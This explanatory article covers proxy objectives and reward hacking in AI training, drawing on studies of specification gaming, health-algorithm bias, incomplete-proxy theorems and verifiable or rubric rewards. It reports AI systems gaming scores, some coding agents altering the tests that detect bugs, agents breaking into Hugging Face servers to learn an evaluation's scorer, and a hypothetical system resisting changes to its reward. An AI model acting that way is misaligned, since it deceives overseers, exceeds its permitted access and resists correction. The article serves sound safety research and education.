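# Specifying the whole objective, not a narrow proxy, when training AI systems that act in the world

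## What a proxy objective is and why systems are trained on one

A proxy objective, or proxy, is a measurable quantity that developers use to train or judge an AI system in place of the outcome they want. A company that wants a useful programming assistant may train it on the number of tests its code passes, and a video site that wants satisfied viewers may train its recommendation system on minutes watched. The true objective is everything the designer or user cares about in the outcome, whether or not anyone has written it down. Developers choose a proxy because it usually overlaps a good deal with the true objective. Problems arise where the two differ, and they tend to grow as the system gets better at raising its score.

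### Reinforcement learning in outline

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by trial and error. The system, usually called an agent, observes its situation and takes an action. The action changes the surroundings, a reward function returns a number for what the agent did or brought about, and the cycle repeats. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, which in current systems is a neural network with adjustable parameters. Over many cycles, the training algorithm adjusts these parameters so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

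Training is meant to increase the total reward a policy collects on average. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) writes the value of a policy π as J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over the ways events might unfold, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less.

Developers package a task, the tools for working on it and a grader, which assigns the score, into a training environment. The grader may be a suite of tests, a person, another AI model, or a reward model, which is trained to predict human judgements. For a robot, the environment may be a physics simulator. For a programming assistant, it may be a folder of code, a command line and a set of tests. Apart from the choice of tasks, only the score conveys to the policy what the designer wants. If the score leaves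 something out, training does not reward the policy for protecting it.

### Why developers settle for a proxy

The simplest reason to train a system on a proxy is that much of what people value is hard to measure. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues give happiness, good judgement, meaningful experiences and human autonomy as examples in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). Clicks and watch time are easy to count, but they often leave out wellbeing or work against it. They argue that some platforms maximised click-through rates as a proxy for enjoyment, and that many users became addicted and their wellbeing fell. They also compare the problem to legislation, which can run to stacks of pages and still need people to interpret its spirit.

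Even when everything that matters can be measured, nobody can list it all. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and it may not be feasible to foresee and penalise every disruption. The vase is an omitted attribute, which is something the true objective values but the proxy leaves out. Breaking it is a side effect, which is a change that the task does not require and the proxy does not count. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify a major disruption. Under some assumptions, the resulting loss has no limit.

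Human attention is also scarce. For an office-cleaning robot, Amodei and colleagues suggest that the right question might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the designer uses questions that are quicker to answer, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. Even brief checks add up over training. One robot arm from 2017, described below, needed up to 10 million time steps of practice in simulation, or roughly 65,000 attempts at 150 steps each. A person who spent one minute judging each attempt would need more than a thousand hours.

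### Two early cases

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The intended objective was to finish the race quickly and, preferably, ahead of the other boats. The proxy was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the route. The game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the intended objective, so it included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

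The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it still scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players. Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the agent raced better than people.

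The second case comes from a DeepMind study, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), in which a simulated arm had to learn to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The intended result was easy to measure, since the simulator could check whether the bricks were stacked. But an untrained arm moving at random almost never stacks anything, so with a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 for everything else, the arm made no progress on the full task.

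The researchers therefore added shaping rewards, which are smaller rewards for partial progress, such as 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the first brick and 0.25 for lifting it. While they were designing these rewards, the arm learned to flip the brick over, because the program calculated the lifting reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. According to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), the intended objective was a red brick on top of a blue one, and the proxy was the height of the red brick's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the brick. Turning the brick upside down raises that face without any stacking, and is much easier than lifting the brick and placing it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top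 of the blue brick.

Popov and colleagues met other failures of the same kind. In one, the arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because stacking meant losing the lifting reward before the stacking reward arrived. The researchers overcame these failures during development, and their trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. It helped that the failures, like the boat's, were obvious on video and did no damage. Amodei and colleagues warn that such faults can often go unnoticed inside a larger system.

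### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The usual wording of the law appears in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), a paper on the auditing of universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

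Amodei and colleagues use their cleaning robot to show how this happens. Normally, the robot's success may be proportional to the amount of bleach it uses, since cleaning more rooms takes more bleach. A designer might therefore reward the robot for using bleach. But bleach use tracked success only while the robot was trying to clean, and the new reward favours any behaviour that empties the bottle, including pouring it down the drain. Optimisation pressure is how far training or search pushes a policy towards the highest proxy score. At low pressure the proxy may work well. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern from earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward first rise together, and then the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. This does not always happen. They cite a study by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings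 and found that optimisation led to the problem in five.

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means scoring well on the proxy in a way that fails the true objective. The agent has not malfunctioned when this happens. Krakovna and colleagues note that a researcher who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can reach high reward may take the flipped block as a good sign. They place it on the same spectrum as Move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the second game against Lee Sedol. Both were unexpected ways to score highly, but only Move 37 did what the designers wanted. A better algorithm can therefore make a slightly wrong specification more dangerous, because it may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would have missed.

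Is it possible to say precisely when a proxy is open to this? Skalse and colleagues, who offer the first formal definition, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy improves the score but makes the real outcome worse. For example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, then switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning the attic raises the score from 0 to 1 but lowers the value to the owner from 2 to 1. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no change of policy can raise the score and lower the value to the owner, even though the reward still omits the kitchen.

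Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies includes every one that chooses its actions with some probability, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is constant. A system cannot learn anything from a constant reward, so almost every useful proxy is hackable in principle. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative, because a proxy counts as hackable if any change in policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, even if training is unlikely to find that change.

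*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test that compares the trained system with a reference policy. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy's behaviour, and says reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the reference policy already achieves. In its driving example, the proxy is average speed, which correlates with shorter commutes in typical human driving. A policy that maximises average speed but does worse on the true reward than typical human drivers is reward hacking. This test seems closer to what a developer needs to know, but applying it still requires an independent way to judge the true outcome, and developers use proxies partly because they lack an easy way to do this.

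A system can also go wrong under a correct reward if it learns to pursue something that only coincided with the goal during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from specification gaming, where the designer specified the wrong reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in the video game CoinRun with a reward only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The reward was already correct, so changing it would not have helped, but placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels helped greatly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two faults can occur together, so a developer cannot tell from a bad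 result alone which one to fix.

### When the system acts in the world

A flawed proxy matters less when the system only answers questions, because a person reads the answer and decides what to do with it. Amodei and colleagues write that systems that output recommendations have relatively limited potential for harm, while systems that directly control something, such as an industrial process, can cause harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

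An agent that acts has more ways to get a high score. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can clean the office, but it can also cover the mess or disable its own camera. A programming agent with access to the command line can fix a bug, or it can alter the tests that detect the bug, as some recent models have done. The agent can also affect the score itself because, as Krakovna and colleagues observe, every task specification exists physically, in a computer's memory or in somebody's head. Their example is a traffic system rewarded for satisfying its users. It can earn a high reward by giving good directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach.

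In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cyber-security evaluation broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

A user can ignore a wrong answer, but a system that acts in the world can also do damage that can't be undone, such as breaking a vase. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent earns reward by chopping trees, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent learned to chop efficiently before it learned to chop sustainably, and it usually cleared the whole area. It eventually recovered and learned restraint if a few trees could still sprout from bare ground, but recovery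 was impossible in a version where nothing grew back after the last tree fell. The reward in this experiment was correct, but a bad proxy does the same kind of damage when the agent can't start again.

Finally, humans check each action less. An agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, and a supervisor who has time to check only the end result will miss much of what happened along the way. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that hides a mess under the rug. The room looks clean at a glance, and only a slower inspection would reveal the mess.

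## Listing what matters, and what each omission costs

Before training starts, a developer can start looking for omitted attributes by listing everyone and everything the system can affect, including people who never use it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that a designer may think of fetching coffee as one task, when the robot also has to avoid harming the people in the break room. It helps to check what else is in the places where the system will act. A coffee robot shares a corridor with people and their laptops, and a programming agent may share a disk with files unrelated to its task.

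Next, the developer marks whether the proxy measures each entry well, badly or not at all. The last and hardest step is to ask, for every entry that the proxy measures badly or ignores, whether the system could raise its score by letting that entry get worse. A self-driving car rewarded for arriving early could gain time by never letting anyone merge, so courtesy to other drivers belongs on the list of things to protect. An entry is less urgent if the system would gain nothing by letting it get worse, although the system may still damage it by accident.

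The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth, advises developers of health care algorithms to work out what information an ideal algorithm would provide before they work with the data. Developers who start from the data at hand may be tempted to call the most convenient column the goal. According to TechTarget, the playbook also recommends that an organisation make a table listing each algorithm's ideal target, actual target and risk of bias.

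### A health programme that used cost as a proxy for need

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used. The software took a year of a patient's insurance claims, without the patient's race, and predicted the cost of their care in the following year as a proxy for how much care they needed.

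The researchers obtained scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and it referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

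Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on why patients with equal need may receive unequal care. Possible reasons include poor transport, demands from work and childcare, low trust in the health system and doctors' biases. Because the score accurately predicted cost, it reflected this unequal care, and predicting cost more accurately would not have helped.

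The researchers estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating swaps of healthier White patients just above the threshold for sicker Black patients just below it, until patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which software can't observe in advance, so a real predictor will probably raise the share by less.

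They then trained three predictors of their own, which differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
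| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three seem like reasonable measures of who might benefit. Switching from cost to chronic conditions made predictions of spending somewhat less accurate and nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group.

There were reasons to predict cost. Part of the programme's purpose was to save money, and the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. That evaluation could not have exposed the omission, because it used the same proxy. Doctors, who made many of the final decisions, corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of the score. The last step of the list might have exposed the omission, because a developer who asked which patients the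 software could overlook without losing accuracy on cost would have identified people who are ill but receive little care.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the training method and inputs the same, and the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. In 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer planned to develop the index into a better measure for a future version.

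Regulators also acted on the study. Government Technology identifies the software as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro and quotes a letter of 25 October 2019 in which two New York officials told the company to show that the software was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

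### How much an omission can cost

The health software only ranked patients, so it could overlook their needs but could not sacrifice those needs to improve a score, as an agent that acts can. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical model of when optimising an incomplete proxy does more harm than good.

The model describes each state s of the world with L numbers, one for each attribute the human values. True utility, U, measures the true objective and rises whenever any attribute rises. Resource use, R(s), also rises with every attribute and must stay within a limit, so once resources run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. The human gives the system a proxy that counts only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The system then changes the world continuously, within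 the resource limit, and pushes the proxy towards the highest value that any possible state allows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. The squares of the four values can sum to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Ad revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use A + B as the proxy.

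Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the recommender starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), a feed with high diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement. Suppose it then raises A and B together and lowers C and D by equal amounts. The starting values and path are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
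| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is a good guide for the first half of this path. At the start, raising revenue by 0.07 lowers diversity by only about 0.01, because raising a low value takes few resources and lowering a high value frees many. At (7, 7, 1, 1) the rates are reversed, and raising revenue by 0.01 lowers diversity by about 0.07. The last 0.14 gained on the proxy lowers true utility by nearly 1.9.

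The same arithmetic gives the true utility lost with each omission. If the system optimises fully and the proxy weights its attributes equally, a proxy with all four attributes leads to a true utility of 20. Leaving out any one lowers this to 17.3, leaving out two lowers it to 14.1, and leaving out three lowers it to 10. With three attributes in the proxy, true utility still ends above its starting value of 16, even though the system drives the fourth attribute to 0.

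Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 applies to any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it counts. If the world settles into a final state under such a proxy, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were above its floor, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final. The theorem does not imply that the result is bad. If the floors are high enough, as in the case with three attributes, the human may still be better off.

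The loss in the recommender example is limited because the floors are at 0. Those floors also keep the example within the model, since a sum of squares rises with each attribute only at values of 0 or more. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For a simpler example with two attributes, let true utility be A + C, the proxy be A alone, and the resource limit be A² + C ≤ 10, with A at least 0. At A = 1, C can be 9 and true utility is 10. At A = 3, C is at most 1 and true utility is at most 4. At A = 10, C is at most −90 and true utility is at most −80. Maximizing A pushes C down to its floor, so true utility ends at about 3.2 if that floor is 0, at −80 if it is −90, and lower still if the floor is lower.

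The general condition is that, for every level of true utility u, the set of states within the resource limit and worth at least u is compact, meaning that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, if the system pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under this condition, any incomplete proxy of the type in Theorem 1 eventually brings true utility down to any given u or below, provided that the floor of at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

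The proof starts with the set of states worth at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. The system can beat that score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and raising one in the proxy, as long as the omitted attribute is still above its floor. A system that keeps approaching the highest possible score must therefore eventually pass the best score in the set, and after that it can only be in states worth less than u. The proof does not depend on the system's algorithm.

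The result depends on each condition. If the two-attribute limit becomes A + C ≤ 10, the system can keep exchanging C for A one for one forever. True utility stays at 10 wherever the system stops on the limit, because the states with true utility of at least u now form an endless strip and the set is no longer compact. More generally, when compactness fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy and a path on which the system maximises the proxy while true utility keeps returning to u or above. Loss is then possible but no longer certain. If the floors are high, the loss is limited, as with the recommender. If optimisation ends early, the human may keep the gains. The recommender, for example, has added 4 to true utility when it reaches (5, 5, 5, 5).

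This suggests that the developer's list should state how much worse each entry could get if the objective omits it. A feed can only become so repetitive, but a user's health can get much worse, so well-being deserves more attention even if both are equally hard to measure.

### Revising the proxy as the world changes

A + B was a good proxy at the start of the recommender's path and a bad one at the end, although nobody changed it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the difference with a quantity called sensitivity. The sensitivity of attribute i is

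(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂R/∂sᵢ),

where the two derivatives are the rates at which true utility and resource use rise with that attribute. It measures how much true utility the human gains from the next small unit of resources spent there. In the example, each attribute adds 1 to utility per point and 2sᵢ to resource use, so its sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. Spending on A or B at the expense of C or D is then an excellent bargain. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1 and there is nothing left to gain.

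Falling sensitivity is also part of Proposition 1, which gives three conditions that together ensure compactness. First, each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and tends to 0. Second, utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute. Third, the resources needed to add another point to an attribute never drop below some positive amount. Diminishing returns and rising resource needs, which are common enough, therefore make endless optimisation of a partial proxy very harmful.

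One remedy is to forbid the system from changing anything the proxy omits. Under this restriction, if the proxy is true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at their current values, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility (Proposition 2). Practical methods for discouraging side effects, which a later section covers, try to approximate this. But the restriction can prevent the system from improving anything. If the recommender must hold diversity and well-being at 7, only 2 of the 100 units of resources remain for revenue and engagement, which already use both units.

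The alternative is to let the human check at regular intervals how the world has changed, then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. Without further assumptions, this can't guarantee any gain. Proposition 3 covers the worst case, a system that gains a tiny amount on a proxy attribute while destroying an enormous amount of an omitted one. A human who wants the best guaranteed result should switch such a system off immediately, for a gain of 0.

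Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it does not destroy resources. It may still reduce diversity or well-being, but only as much as it needs to in order to raise something in the proxy. Under this assumption, the human can choose a proxy that is safe for a while (Theorem 3). The human picks the J attributes with the strictly highest sensitivities and again uses true utility, with the other attributes held fixed, as the proxy. Close enough to the current state, any efficient change that raises this proxy also raises true utility, because it moves resources from where they are worth less to where they are worth more. The guarantee is local because sensitivities shift as the world changes.

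How often the human needs to check depends on how fast the system changes the world. If the system changes it at a speed below ε and the time between checks is δ, the world moves less than εδ between checks. Proposition 4 guarantees improvement as long as everything within that distance lies inside the safe region. In the recommender example, a human who checks whenever A and B have each risen by 1 will find the world at (5, 5, 5, 5) on the fourth check and can stop there. A human who checks whenever they have each risen by 3 first sees (4, 4, 5.8, 5.8) and keeps the proxy, because A and B still have the highest sensitivities. By the next check the world is at (7, 7, 1, 1) and the whole gain is lost. The human could then switch the proxy to C + D and retrace the path, but only if lost well-being can recover.

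The guarantee can also stop holding before the system reaches the best state. Suppose the recommender is at (3, 3, 3, 8.5), where true utility is 17.5, and the proxy can count only two attributes. Three are now equally sensitive, so any proxy must omit one of them, and the system might take resources from that one instead of from well-being, where they are plentiful. Proposition 5 avoids this by combining the two remedies. At each step, the proxy counts the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system leaves the rest unchanged. From (1, 1, 7, 7), it can first trade diversity for revenue and reach (5, 1, 5, 7), with a true utility of 18, then trade well-being for engagement and reach (5, 5, 5, 5), with a true utility of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges on the best state if attributes have diminishing or constant returns and the resource limit has a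 matching convex shape.

These results require someone to check often and a system that changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. The off switch has to work, and the system must not interfere with changes to its proxy. The human must also know which attributes currently matter most, including those that nobody put in the proxy. This is easier than writing down the whole objective, because the human only has to compare attributes at the present state, but it doesn't protect an attribute that nobody has thought of. Knowing that well-being matters most also helps little if the designers couldn't measure well-being. The results are theorems about a simplified world, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that each of the assumptions behind Proposition 5 is hard to meet in practice. Still, the results give developers a reason to plan the second proxy before releasing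 a system trained on the first.

### Proxies as incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem between people. Ideally, an employer would write a complete contract, which specifies what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that this is routinely impossible. Their example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, seems complete but does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or a delivery of rotten peas.

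Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match each reason that contracts are incomplete with a reason that reward functions are faulty. Even the contingencies that people foresee take effort to cover. Some contract terms are useless because a court could not verify them, much as some rewards are useless because engineers do not know how to implement them. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should look for the best incomplete reward instead of treating each gap as a mistake.

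People sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose. If they expect to know more later, they may prefer to sign a simple one and renegotiate. Renegotiating corresponds to revising the proxy, and it raises the question of whether to release a system now or wait for better information about what to reward.

Adding another measurable entry to a proxy can make the result worse. In jobs with several duties, strong incentives for the duties an employer can measure can draw effort away from the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who argued that it may be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by their pupils' test scores, because teachers paid by scores would neglect skills such as creative problem-solving. A designer might likewise reward a self-driving car for speed less strongly than its sensors would allow, so that a crude reward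 for cooperative driving still has some effect.

An employer can also give the worker a share in the final result, and in the extreme case sell the worker the firm. The equivalent for an AI system is to include wider measures of success in its rewards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a photo-tagging system on a social network might also receive rewards linked to the network's size, advertising revenue, staff retention and bad publicity. An offensive tag would probably worsen all of these, even if nobody had thought to penalise that tag. But such signals arrive late and have many causes, so the system may learn little from them about any one tag.

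The comparison with employment is imperfect because workers have interests of their own, while the designer chooses an AI system's goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict still arises whenever the stated reward differs from what people value. They call a system weakly strategic if it does well on its own reward while leaving people worse off, as the boat in the lagoon did. A strongly strategic system could also resist a new reward function, because the change would lower its score under the old one. Changing the reward would then be difficult, as renegotiating a contract is for firms, and the difficulty would depend partly on the original reward. This is why the off switch in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has to work.

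Contracts between people also work better than their wording suggests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield return to the robot that knocks over a vase while moving boxes, and ask what a human mover would do under a contract that pays only for boxes moved. The mover would walk around the vase, knowing that courts, employers and neighbours would all treat breaking it as wrong. The contract therefore has an implied term against breaking the vase. The penalty might be a bill, a lost job, a bad reputation or embarrassment.

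A fixed rule about vases would not capture that term. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, most people would want the mover to hurry and let the vase break. If the vase is sacred to those patients, most people may not want that. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that a system should learn to predict whether the people around it would judge an action wrongful in its context, and penalize the action accordingly. They offer this as a research programme, not a finished method. The prediction would fill some gaps in a developer's list, but it would also be a learned proxy and could be wrong about situations unlike those it was trained on.

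## Choosing the form of the training signal

After listing what matters, a developer has to turn some of it into a number that training can increase. The table compares five common ways to do this. Many systems combine several.

| Form | How it becomes a number | What it captures | What it typically misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | A formula adds up weighted quantities, such as distance and crashes | Anything the designer can name and sense | Attributes nobody listed | Designers' time to choose and check the weights |
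| Automatic test | A program returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail | Results with a checkable right answer | Qualities without a test, such as readable code | Writing the tests and running them |
| Measurement from the world | A sensor or record supplies a figure, such as heart rate or sales | Real consequences, including ones no expert foresaw | Effects on anything not measured | Slow feedback and real mistakes |
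| Reward model | A neural network predicts a person's judgement | Qualities people recognise but can't define | Whatever the raters overlooked | Collecting human judgements |
| Rubric or principles with an AI grader | The grader marks each criterion and a formula combines the marks | Several qualities of open-ended work | Faults outside the criteria, and the grader's own errors | Experts' time and a fee for each grading |

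### Hand-written rewards and their weights

A hand-written reward has to put very different things on one scale. For driving, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car.

A reward function can include the right terms but give them the wrong weights. Suppose a designer gives a self-driving car +1 for each kilometre, −100 for each crash and 0 for standing still. A car that crashes once every N kilometres earns N − 100 over that distance, so driving scores higher than parking when N is above 100. Few people would accept a car that crashes every 150 km, but under this reward it scores higher by driving than by parking.

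These weights are illustrative, but the method comes from Knox and colleagues, who compare three trips: one that succeeds, one that crashes halfway, and one where the car stays parked. For a 10 km trip, the rewards above come to 10, −95 and 0. Driving and parking are therefore equally good at 9.5 successful trips per crash, or one crash every 100 km, counting the 5 km driven before the crash. The designer can also start from an acceptable crash rate and calculate the penalty. If driving should be worthwhile only with at least a million kilometres between crashes, the penalty must be a million times the reward for a kilometre.

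Knox and colleagues applied such checks to published rewards from research on self-driving cars. Of the nine they could evaluate, seven gave a higher total reward for crashing halfway through a trip than for staying parked. All nine favoured driving over staying parked even at 2,000 times the estimated crash rate of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

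If the penalty for crashing is large, a car that still crashes often in training may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value. They are more wary of tuning the reward weights until the agent behaves well, which all eight research teams that described their process had done. Weights chosen this way may suit only the algorithm, conditions and length of training that the designer tried.

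### Automatic tests

If a program can check the answer to a task, developers can use the result as the reward in training. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), is widely used for mathematics and code. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents keep building on their own software, gives a reward of 1 for a new feature if the software passes every check and 0 otherwise. Most of its test suites also cover features from earlier steps, so an agent generally can't pass if it breaks them.

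When the task is to make a software library faster, the reward is c × v, where c is 1 if the library's outputs are correct and v is 1 if its average speed-up is greater than that of a reference solution. Each is 0 otherwise. Because the two are multiplied, extra speed can't make up for wrong outputs, as it could in a weighted sum. However, the average counts a function that has become slower as unchanged, so an agent could make one function four times slower without losing any reward, as long as the others were fast enough.

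Tests also sometimes accept wrong answers (false positives) or reject right ones (false negatives). If developers know how often each happens, they can correct for it, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) do in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Suppose a test accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of right ones. Right answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 from every reward and dividing by 0.7 brings the averages back to 1 and 0.

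This works if the errors are random, but a policy in training repeats whatever earned a reward, so it may give more and more of the wrong answers that a test accepts. Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one account in which training tolerates errors in up to 20 percent of rewards, and any reward hacking comes from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. In the other account, training amplifies even a trace of hacking, and systematic errors can delay learning, stall it or make it collapse. The disagreement may partly be about the kind of error. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) put realistic bugs into tests for mathematics, code and tool use, and found that simple search and learning methods could exploit them to earn high rewards with few correct answers. It advises developers to try many unusual inputs on a test before training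 on it.

A test without bugs can still fail to check for what the user wanted. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) cites evidence of this problem in tests for coding agents, and adds that running the tests remains a bottleneck in training these agents.

### Reward models, rubrics and principles

Many questions in medicine, science and everyday work have no single right answer to check. For these, developers can train a reward model on human ratings, using the procedure described in the next section. A reward model suits qualities that people recognise but struggle to define, such as whether a movement looks natural. But it can learn only from what the raters noticed, so it may give a perfect score to a room where the mess is hidden under the rug.

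A rubric states the criteria openly. Someone writes a list of desirable and undesirable features, usually for one particular prompt, and an AI grader marks whether each is present. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the marks as follows, ignoring the minus signs on the weights of undesirable features:

reward = (weights of desirable features present + weights of undesirable features absent) ÷ sum of all weights.

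Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives a weight of 5 to telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 to asking about current medication, and −2 to suggesting a drug dose. An answer that tells the user to call an ambulance but doesn't ask about medication gets 5 points. It gets another 2 for not suggesting a dose, so its score is (5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared rubric-based rewards with rewards based on a single overall rating from an AI grader. The best rubric-based version scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, on the medical benchmark HealthBench.

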